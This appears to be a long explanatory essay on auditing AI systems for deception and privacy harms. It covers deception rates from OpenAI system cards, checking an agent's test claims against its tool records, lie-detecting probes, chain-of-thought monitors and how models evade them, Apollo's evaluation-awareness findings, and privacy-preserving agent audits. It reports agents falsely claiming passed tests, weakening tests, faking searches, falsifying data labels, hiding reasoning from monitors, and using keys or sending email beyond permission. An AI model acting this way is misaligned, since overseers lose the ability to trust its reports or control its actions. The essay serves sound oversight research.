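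OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition sensibly excludes honest mistakes, but it can miss deception by omission. For example, a coding agent could run tests, see three fail and not mention them, without telling the programmer anything false. Anthropic notes that lie detectors have the same limitation because they score only what a model asserts.

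Checking facts seems to expose the least user data, but it can still leak some. OpenAI measured GPT-5's errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use by having a model with web access check each claim. A search that combines a rare illness with the name of a small town could reveal a user's identity to the search engine, so a private audit should use stored reference material where it can. The checking model also makes mistakes. Human reviewers who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time, although OpenAI found on inspection that the model tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did.

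### Checking the claim against the record

A false report is the easiest kind of deception to audit privately, because a program can compare the claim with the record without anyone reading either. To check the claim about tests, the program would run inside the company as follows.

1. **Find the claim.** A language model reads the agent's final reply and chooses one of three labels: it says the tests passed, it says something else about tests, or it doesn't mention them.
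2. **Find the action.** The program searches the tool record for a command that started the tests after the agent's last change to the code. It then reads the exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded.
3. **Compare.** Each reply that says the tests passed counts as a match, a mismatch or, if part of the record is missing, unknown.
4. **Release the totals.** The auditor gets the number of replies in each group and the mismatch rate, but no code, file names or conversations.

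Suppose the program checks 50,000 tasks and finds 20,000 replies that say the tests passed. In 600 of these, the record shows no successful run, and in another 400 the record is incomplete. The mismatch rate is at least 3% of claims, and would be 5% if every unknown case were a mismatch. The 600 mismatches are 1.2% of all tasks. The auditor and the company should therefore agree in advance on the denominator, the product, the dates and how to treat missing records.

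They also have to define what counts as a test run. An agent might say that "the tests" passed after running only 10 of 200. It might run them all, then change another line without rerunning them. It might also rely on a run from an earlier session or by another agent. Some of these cases are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than its predecessor did. If the company could choose the definition after seeing the results, it could reclassify many mismatches as matches.

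The tool record must come from the software that executed the commands, not from the agent's summary. The agreed program should stay the same throughout the audit, and the company should commit to the log before it knows which tasks the auditor will check.

Even a careful count depends on how accurately the model labels claims. If it wrongly labeled 1% of the 30,000 other replies as containing a claim, and no tests ran in those tasks, 300 of the 600 mismatches would be false alarms. The auditor can measure this error by giving the agent her own tasks and reading the replies. However, customers' tasks may differ from hers, and the agent may word its replies to them differently.

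The mismatch rate also misses some forms of deception. An agent could weaken a test until it passed and then truthfully report success. It could also write "everything works now", which the program might not count as a claim about tests. The rate doesn't show why a mismatch occurred, either. The agent may have lost its connection and misread an old result, or it may have invented the result to finish the task. Both mislead the programmer, so the rate is still worth knowing, but it doesn't measure how often the agent lies intentionally.

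An auditor who cannot get the tool record can test the model in a situation where she already knows the truth. OpenAI did this by giving models tasks with broken browsing tools. Its older o3 model gave a deceptive answer in 61% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5. Outsiders can repeat these tests with their own prompts, but OpenAI's rates apply only to situations designed to invite deception.

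### What OpenAI measured on real traffic

For the GPT-5 release in August 2025, OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitor, a second model that reads the tested model's reasoning, flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning version.

On an internal set of labelled conversations, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% figure depends on how many of the labelled conversations were deceptive, which OpenAI did not state, so it can't simply be applied to real traffic. If half of them were deceptive, the monitor must have flagged about 20% of the honest ones. On real traffic it flagged only 2.1% of everything, so it must have flagged a much smaller share of honest conversations there. The true rate of deception for GPT-5 could be as high as 2.5% if every flag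 was right, or much lower if many were wrong. The fall in deception from o3 to GPT-5 is better supported than either model's rate, provided that the monitor worked equally well on both.

OpenAI has since begun to estimate such rates before release, using a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades that reply. Once the new model is in use, they run the same graders on its real conversations to check the forecast.

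The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured later. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An auditor would prefer the tool record to a forecast for behaviours like this, in which the model falsely reports an action.

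| Comparison | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) and o3, August 2025 | Representative ChatGPT conversations | Deception flagged in 2.1% and 4.8% of responses |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, April 2026 | Replayed ChatGPT conversations | Some kinds of deception more common, others less |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | 54,218 replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | Minor misbehaviour flagged in 13.62% and 19.46% of tasks, serious misbehaviour in 0.063% and 0.135% |

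The figures for Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They cover all the misbehaviour that OpenAI tracks in its programming agent, not just deception, and the minor cases include overstating confidence or success. The rows therefore don't show whether deception has become more or less common since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats the replayed rates mainly as a warning of large increases, which is reasonable for such rough estimates.

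Protecting users' privacy can distort the results. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 invented facts more often than GPT-5.4, but suspects that removing personal details caused some false alarms. For example, if the software deletes a date from the user's message, a reply that mentions the date may look invented. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. An auditor looking for false claims about uploaded medical records would find no relevant conversations in that sample.

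### What an outsider could confirm

No outsider can recalculate the 2.1% without the conversations and the model's written reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll, who both work at OpenAI, tested how well an outsider could estimate such rates from public data in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those in private traffic.

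The public data roughly showed which problems were common and which were rare, but 95% of the predictions were only accurate to within a factor of about 11. If the real rate were 1 in 1,000, the estimate could be anywhere from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 91. Estimates this rough may be enough to question a company's claim that a problem almost never happens, but not to confirm a fall from 4.8% to 2.1%.

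An outside auditor would have to grade answers without seeing the model's written reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Public data worked worst for agents. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, including false claims of completed work, as for the other kinds. The public dataset WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without agent actions. An outsider would learn far more from the company's tool records about how often agents falsely claim to have run tests.

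Outside testers can also look for deception before release. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

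### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help an auditor distinguish a mistake from deception. If an agent reports that its tests passed but the tool record shows no test run, the reasoning might show that the agent confused two projects, or that it decided to report success because the tests were taking too long. OpenAI has found that monitoring the reasoning is substantially more informative than monitoring only actions and final answers.

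A model's actions alone often reveal serious damage, such as deleted files. They are less useful when deception looks like incompetence. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its answers don't show whether it couldn't do better or chose not to.

Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had little ability to control its reasoning on request. In September, it reported that Astra had significantly more control over its reasoning than earlier models, could do more without writing out its reasoning, and was less likely to include incriminating information in what it did write. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than its predecessor. But if the trend continues, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its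 current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

In the comparison between Astra and Sol, OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed tasks by having a model judge the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's, some of the fall in flagged misbehaviour could be due to worse detection instead of better behaviour. This is less likely for the serious cases, because OpenAI's examples, such as using a secret key without permission, are visible in the agent's actions. It is a bigger concern for minor deception, where the chain of thought may be the only evidence.

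An auditor should treat an openly deceptive chain of thought as strong evidence of deception, but an innocent-looking one as much weaker evidence of honesty. The auditor should also ask the company to report how many deceptive answers its monitor finds with and without access to the reasoning. If the number flagged from the reasoning falls while the number of answers that contradict the tool record stays the same, the monitor is probably missing more deception.

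A model's reasoning can be as private as the conversation. A model helping someone write to her doctor may repeat her symptoms while planning the letter. The company's monitor can read the reasoning and release only a label, as it can with the conversation.

### How well lie detectors work

To test a lie detector, researchers need replies that they know are lies. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, defines a lie by the model's own beliefs. EleutherAI, a research group that used the same definition in a lie-detection competition, explains that researchers ask a model the same question several times without any pressure to lie, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. A later reply that contradicts this answer counts as a lie, so a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle is mistaken rather than lying.

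Existing detectors consistently missed some of the lies in Liars' Bench, especially those a reader couldn't recognise from the transcript alone. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained on Liars' Bench also did much worse on new kinds of lie. Their average AUROC on these was 0.67, which means they scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply only about two times in three.

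The average combines very different results for different kinds of lie. On Meta's Llama, the probes did no better than chance on deliberately wrong answers, but their AUROC was about 0.80 when the model misdescribed its own character. The misdescriptions may have been easier to detect because hidden instructions sometimes told the model to lie, as they had in the training examples. On the deliberately wrong answers, probes did best with the text and a summary of the word probabilities. Adding activations made them slightly worse, so more access can make an auditor's detector more confident without making it more accurate.

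Other comparisons are also mixed. *Caught in the Act* (2025) compares probes with a text-only judge on six open models. Detection accuracy was below 70% for models with under 3 billion parameters, but reached 80% for larger ones and 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The test used artificial data, so the results may not apply to private conversations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites several studies in which probes matched or beat text-only monitors, but also one in which access to a model's internals did not help an automated auditor.

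One possible explanation for the failures is that a probe learns something that merely accompanies lies in its training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common method that trains a probe on simple facts, which the model states under instructions to be honest or dishonest. In later tests, such probes also responded to patterns unrelated to deception. Training a probe on many kinds of falsehood, as *Telling FIBS* does, might work better.

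The test data can also be wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie for such experiments often don't believe the opposite of what they say. If a model represents the false answer as true, a detector that finds no lie may be right. They therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the chain of thought. An auditor should ask for similar evidence before accepting a detector's published score.

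### Running a probe without releasing activations

The tool record is better evidence than a probe for checking whether an agent ran tests. A probe might help with claims that no record can verify, such as the agent's statement that it was confident. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought.

Activations are numbers that the model computes from the conversation and uses to write its reply. If the reply depends on the user's pregnancy, some activations will probably reflect the pregnancy, and a probe trained to detect it could find it. Someone with a copy of the model might also be able to reconstruct parts of the conversation from them. Like raw transcripts, activations from a long conversation are likely to be unique, so removing the user's name would not make them anonymous.

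The company could keep the activations on its own computers and run the auditor's probe there.

1. **Training.** The auditor supplies invented or public conversations with known lies. The company runs them through the model and gives her the activations, which contain nothing from private users.
2. **Fixing the probe.** She trains the probe and sends it to the company. Both sides agree on the model version, the layer, the score that counts as a flag and the conversations to check.
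3. **Scoring.** The company's system runs the private conversations through the model and applies the probe to each reply, then deletes the activations.
4. **Release.** The auditor receives the number of replies in each range of scores, with noise or a minimum group size to protect individuals.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b

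Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, averaged over the reply, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The company can't tell from the weights what the probe detects, so a dishonest auditor could submit one that detects pregnancy and claim that it detects lies. Before running the probe on real conversations, the company should test it on invented ones that differ in private details like this.

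Releasing exact scores for individual replies would also be risky. Each score gives one equation with d unknown activations, so an auditor who ran d sufficiently different probes on the same reply could solve for all of them. Releasing only totals and limiting the number of probes makes this much harder. The company could also use a secure enclave to prove that it ran the agreed probe.

The totals would still not measure how often the chatbot lies. If lies are rare, false alarms could far outnumber them. To correct for this, the auditor would need the probe's error rates. She could estimate how many lies it misses only by testing it on lies collected elsewhere, and that estimate may not hold for the chatbot's own lies, because probes do much worse on unfamiliar kinds. For now, a probe is more useful for choosing which replies an authorised reviewer should read than for telling the public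 how often a chatbot lies.

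## Auditing agents, images, voice and screens

A program can check from an agent's tool record whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run. It is harder to tell whether the user allowed the agent's actions, because that depends on her instructions and everything else that happened during the task.

### A whole task and the people in it

An auditor can often judge a chatbot by single replies, but the same step by an agent can be right in one task and wrong in another. Typing a passport number into an airline's form is fine if the user asked for a ticket, but not if she only asked for prices. The auditor should therefore count tasks instead of tool calls.

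Records of whole tasks are also much larger. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,080 screenshots from 241 tasks that agents carried out on phones and PCs, or about 17 per task. Nearly a quarter of the tasks involved more than one app.

Every extra step can bring in people who never consented, such as the colleagues whose emails the agent reads, the friends in a holiday photo, and anyone within hearing of a voice assistant.

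Software can't recognise all of this material by its form. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that what counts as private on a screen depends on the task, the recipient and the user's role. A client's address belongs on a delivery form but not in an email to another client, and a detector that looks for addresses would treat both the same way.

### How often identifiers survive

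Finding personal details is difficult even in plain text. The best model in *REDACT* (2026), a test in 25 languages, had an F1 score of 0.636. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of personal details found) with precision (the share of flags that are correct).

**Screens.** Wang and colleagues asked eight models to find the private items in screenshots. On phones, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time, but found only 52.9% of the items. On PCs, where screens are more crowded, they found 13.5%. An item counted as found only if the model read its text and drew a box that closely matched the true one. Masking the models' boxes might therefore still have hidden part of some items counted as missed, but this is unlikely to explain a result as low as 13.5%.

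A detector trained on pictures of web pages can do better than one that first extracts the text. *WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) generated 44,865 artificial images of shopping pages and scored detectors from 0 to 1 on how well they located the marked items. On pages modelled on a shop that was not in the training data, two text-reading systems scored 0.183 and 0.357, while the image-trained detector scored 0.753 and a slower version of it scored 0.842. But the image-trained detector also marks product names and pictures, so an auditor relying on it might not be able to see what an agent had bought.

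Zhao marked more than names because order numbers and delivery dates can identify people too. An earlier study found that the shop and date of four card purchases could single out 90% of 1.1 million people. Forms also show details before the user has finished typing them, so the images include half-completed fields such as "New M" for a city.

**Voice.** A recording can identify someone by their voice or by what they say. In *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization*, Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak (2026) built a system that transcribes speech as it arrives, looks for identifying words and reads the text out in an artificial voice, with a delay of about 0.7 seconds. It hides the voice well, as speaker-matching software had an error rate of 44 to 48% on the artificial voices, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 0.4 to 10.5% on the original voices.

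The words are a bigger problem. On clean transcripts, the detectors that Kacprzak and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.83 to 0.88 for names, places, dates and similar details. On short chunks of live speech, where the transcription got 24% of the words wrong, the F1 fell to between 0.48 and 0.55.

The artificial voice also removes evidence of the speaker's emotions. A classifier's average success at recognising emotions fell from 71% on the original recordings to 29% on the anonymised ones. An auditor checking whether a voice assistant takes advantage of users who sound upset could no longer hear who was upset.

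**Removing one speaker.** When only one of two people has agreed to an audit, the company could try to delete the other's speech from the recording. *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings* (Colonel, Katzman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with standard tools on 48 conversations between clinicians and patients, averaging 42 minutes. The tools left some of the clinician's speech in 39 recordings when deleting the clinician, and some of the patient's speech in 43 when deleting the patient. They left an average of 33 seconds of the patient's speech, about 1% of a recording but long enough to include a name or a diagnosis.

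Colonel and colleagues then used language models to look for the leftovers. The combination with the best F1 found 87% of them, but two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. Someone would still have to check the flagged passages by listening to them, and would then hear the person who had not agreed.

### One trip booked from an inbox

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book me a return train to Lyon for the conference. The dates are in Ana's email. Spend no more than €150, and don't email anyone." To check whether the agent exceeded these instructions, an auditor needs to know which tool it used at each step, what kind of information it gave the tool, where that information went and what permission the agent had.

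| What the full record contains | Tool | Type of argument | Destination | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search words and 40 matching emails | Mail search | Search words | User's mailbox | Given |
| Ana's email, which mentions her illness | Mail reader | Message number | User's mailbox | Given |
| Screenshots of the timetable, one with a chat notification | Browser | Travel dates | Rail company | Given |
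| The user's name, date of birth and card number | Web form | Identity and payment details | Rail company | Given, up to €150 |
| A message telling Ana when the user will arrive | Mail sender | Free text | Outside address | Refused |

The full record would also contain the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning, the time of each step and the content of every page it opened. A model on the company's computers could read all this, fill in the last four columns and give the auditor only those. She would see that the agent sent an email against instructions, without learning about Ana's illness or the user's card number.

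But she would miss other violations:

- **Wrong values.** A €240 ticket, or a ticket for the wrong week, looks the same as the right one.
- **Split payments.** Two bookings of €140 each stay under the limit separately but break it together.
- **Wrong content.** If the user had allowed a message to Ana, the record wouldn't show that the agent had attached a passport scan.
- **Wrong recipient.** One outside address looks like any other.
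- **False permission.** An attacker's email in the inbox might read "also book a room for my assistant". If the model mistakes this for the user's instruction, it will mark the booking as permitted.

The company's computers could catch several of these by comparing the values before discarding them. They could report whether the total was under €150, whether the dates matched Ana's email and whether the user had named the recipient. Consistent placeholders would help with recipients. *CAPED* (2026) describes a system that replaces names in an agent's instructions and screenshots with labels such as PERSON_1, so the agent can still tell people apart. An auditor could use these labels to see that a message meant for one person went to another, without learning either name. The system also logs each time a user is asked to reveal something hidden, which would be useful evidence of permission.

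These comparisons cover only violations the auditor has thought of. To find others, an authorised reviewer would have to read a small sample of full records.

### Assessing an encrypted tool call

Ideally, a safety check would stop the email to Ana before the agent sent it. An outside company could run this check, but it would normally have to see the user's instructions, the proposed tool call and what came before. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that lets an outsider assess a tool call without being able to read it. SealCall divides the work between three separate domains.

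1. **Agent.** The agent proposes a tool call and waits.
2. **User's control.** A trusted program reads the instructions, the call and the relevant history, turns them into a list of numbers and encrypts it. Only this program has the key.
3. **Audit service.** The outside company compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe calls. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them.
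4. **Decision.** The trusted program decrypts the results and allows or blocks the call. If the call has changed in the meantime, it needs a new check.

If *z* represents the proposed call and p₁ to p_K are the unsafe examples, the score is the highest similarity between the call and any example:

s = max(z·p₁, z·p₂, …, z·p_K)

The program blocks the call if *s* reaches a threshold chosen in advance. Encryption introduces tiny errors into the scores, but in all 760 comparisons the decision was the same as without encryption.

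Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed calls from two public benchmarks, of which 535 were unsafe. It achieved an F1 of 0.840 and wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe calls. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a harmless task with 20 calls would have about a 91% chance of at least one wrong block. A simpler statistical method with the same input achieved a higher F1 of 0.913, and it can also run on encrypted data.

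The encrypted calculation took an average of 0.176 seconds on an ordinary processor, or 0.663 seconds including preparation but not network transfer. Checking 20 calls would add about 13 seconds to a task, which is tolerable when booking a train but annoying in a live conversation.

The results also show that a reduced record can mislead. A classifier that used only the name of the tool had an F1 of 0.846, compared with 0.812 for SealCall at the same setting, apparently because some tools in these benchmarks are more suspicious than others. Luo and colleagues then wrote 80 scenarios that kept the call and its history the same but varied the permission, for example by changing the authorised recipient. Each scenario required four correct decisions, two on a permitted version and two on a forbidden one. Neither SealCall nor any alternative got all four right in any scenario, while random guessing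 would have done so in about five of the 80. The scenarios were artificial, but they test what the auditor of the Lyon trip wants to know.

Encryption hides the content of the check but not its timing or the size and layout of the data. The audit service can see how often the agent requests a check, and if it can also observe what the agent does next, it may be able to guess the task. SealCall also relies on the service to follow the protocol. A dishonest service could return a false score, and SealCall provides no proof of correct calculation that would reveal this.

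Only the user's side receives the verdicts, so the trusted programs would have to report totals before an auditor could publish how often agents exceed their instructions.

### Turning a privacy policy into rules

An agent's tool call can follow the user's instructions and still break the company's privacy policy. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) introduces a program that runs alongside an agent on the user's own computer and checks for such violations.

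1. **Extracting the rules.** Several language models read the policy and list each type of data, how the company collects it, what it is for, who may receive it and how long the company keeps it.
2. **Voting.** In tests with four models, the tool kept only the types of data that at least three of them had found.
3. **Watching the agent.** A detector called Presidio, made by Microsoft, looks for personal details in the text passing between the user, the agent and outside tools.
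4. **Checking.** The tool compares each detail with the rules. An email address might be acceptable if the user provided it, the task needs it and the policy names the recipient. Otherwise, the tool warns the user or blocks the step.

Voting makes the rules more reliable if the models make different mistakes. If each model is right with probability α, and *m* out of *M* models agree on a rule, the probability that the rule is correct is

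1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − α) ÷ α)^(2m − M))

With an α of 0.8 and three of four models in agreement, this is 94%. The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent, but they may well misread the same vague clause in the same way, so the true figure is probably lower.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how four agents, without the tool, handled US Social Security numbers. All four refused to enter a number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, only the agent based on GPT-4o still refused. DeepSeek's agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, while the agents based on Claude and Gemini went ahead. None of the four companies' privacy policies explicitly protected these numbers, so Zheng and colleagues added their own rule to block them. The models are now old, but an auditor can easily repeat the test on new ones with invented numbers.

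The tool's results are less convincing when it finds no problems. It can't check personal details that Presidio misses, and Presidio found 75% of them in one set of 100 prompts and 52% in another set of 100 samples. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) also reports that Presidio missed 159 names in tutoring transcripts. The tool also judges how long a company keeps data only by whether the data reappear while the agent is running, so a company that promised to delete an address after 30 days but kept it for years could pass.

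The tool caused little delay in the three agents that completed the timing test, adding 0.12 to 0.51 seconds per task, plus a one-time start-up of about four seconds.

### What Google learned about images without looking at them

Google's November 2026 analysis of image requests covered 2.1 million Gemini conversations, with over 5.2 million prompts, from 90 days in early 2026. It used Urania with a total ε of at most 0.04 for each conversation. Tucker-Ray and colleagues sorted the requests into about 800 clusters in five categories (social and viral images, marketing, education, products, and architecture) and asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation.

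Nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral images involved people. Users in this category asked for a completely new attempt about twice as often as for a small change, and rarely asked for jokes or memes. Requests for product pictures and educational material also often included people. For architectural images, users mostly specified where things should go and how to light them.

These figures cover only some image requests. Tucker-Ray and colleagues left out unclear conversations. In the social category, they kept only the clusters that matched trends they already knew from the media and other posts, which would probably have excluded a new kind of abuse.

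The analysis also used only text, so no person or model examined the pictures that users uploaded or Gemini produced. Tucker-Ray and colleagues give the example of a user who uploads pictures of a dog and a world leader and writes "make this look like this". The text alone reveals almost nothing about the result. A request to change a woman's clothes could come from a shop or from someone who wants to humiliate a former partner. The study counted requests to change clothing, but it can't show how many were harmful or how often Gemini refused.

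An auditor could ask the company to run a vision model on the pictures and release only noisy counts, such as the number of sexualised images of real people. That would protect the people in the pictures about as well as Google's analysis did. As with text, the auditor would have to measure the model's error rate on other material.

### Live voice and continuous screen capture

Kacprzak and colleagues measured how well their system hid voices on audiobook recordings, and how well it found identifying words in spoken commands and artificial dialogues. They did not test it on a real conversation, where people interrupt each other and may answer questions meant for someone else. The anonymised speech also lasted about a third longer than the original, so it could fall minutes behind during a long conversation without pauses.

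The screenshot tests used separate images, not continuous recordings. Zhao's faster detector takes about 20 milliseconds per image, quick enough for video at 30 frames per second, but a detector has many more chances to fail on video. Suppose a message stays on the screen for 30 frames and the detector hides it in 95% of them. If its errors were independent, the chance that at least one frame would show the message is

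1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

In practice, a detector that misses a message in one frame will often miss it in the next, so the chance could be lower. The detector could also carry a mask forward from one frame to the next, but scrolling, pop-up notifications and video calls would make this harder. Neither SealCall nor AudAgent fills the gap. Luo and colleagues only suggest images and audio as possible extensions of SealCall, and Zheng and colleagues checked only text with AudAgent.

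The obvious next test would have a system record volunteers, all of whom have consented, as they mention planted names and show planted messages on their screens. The auditor would know every detail the system should have hidden, so she could count the ones it failed to hide.
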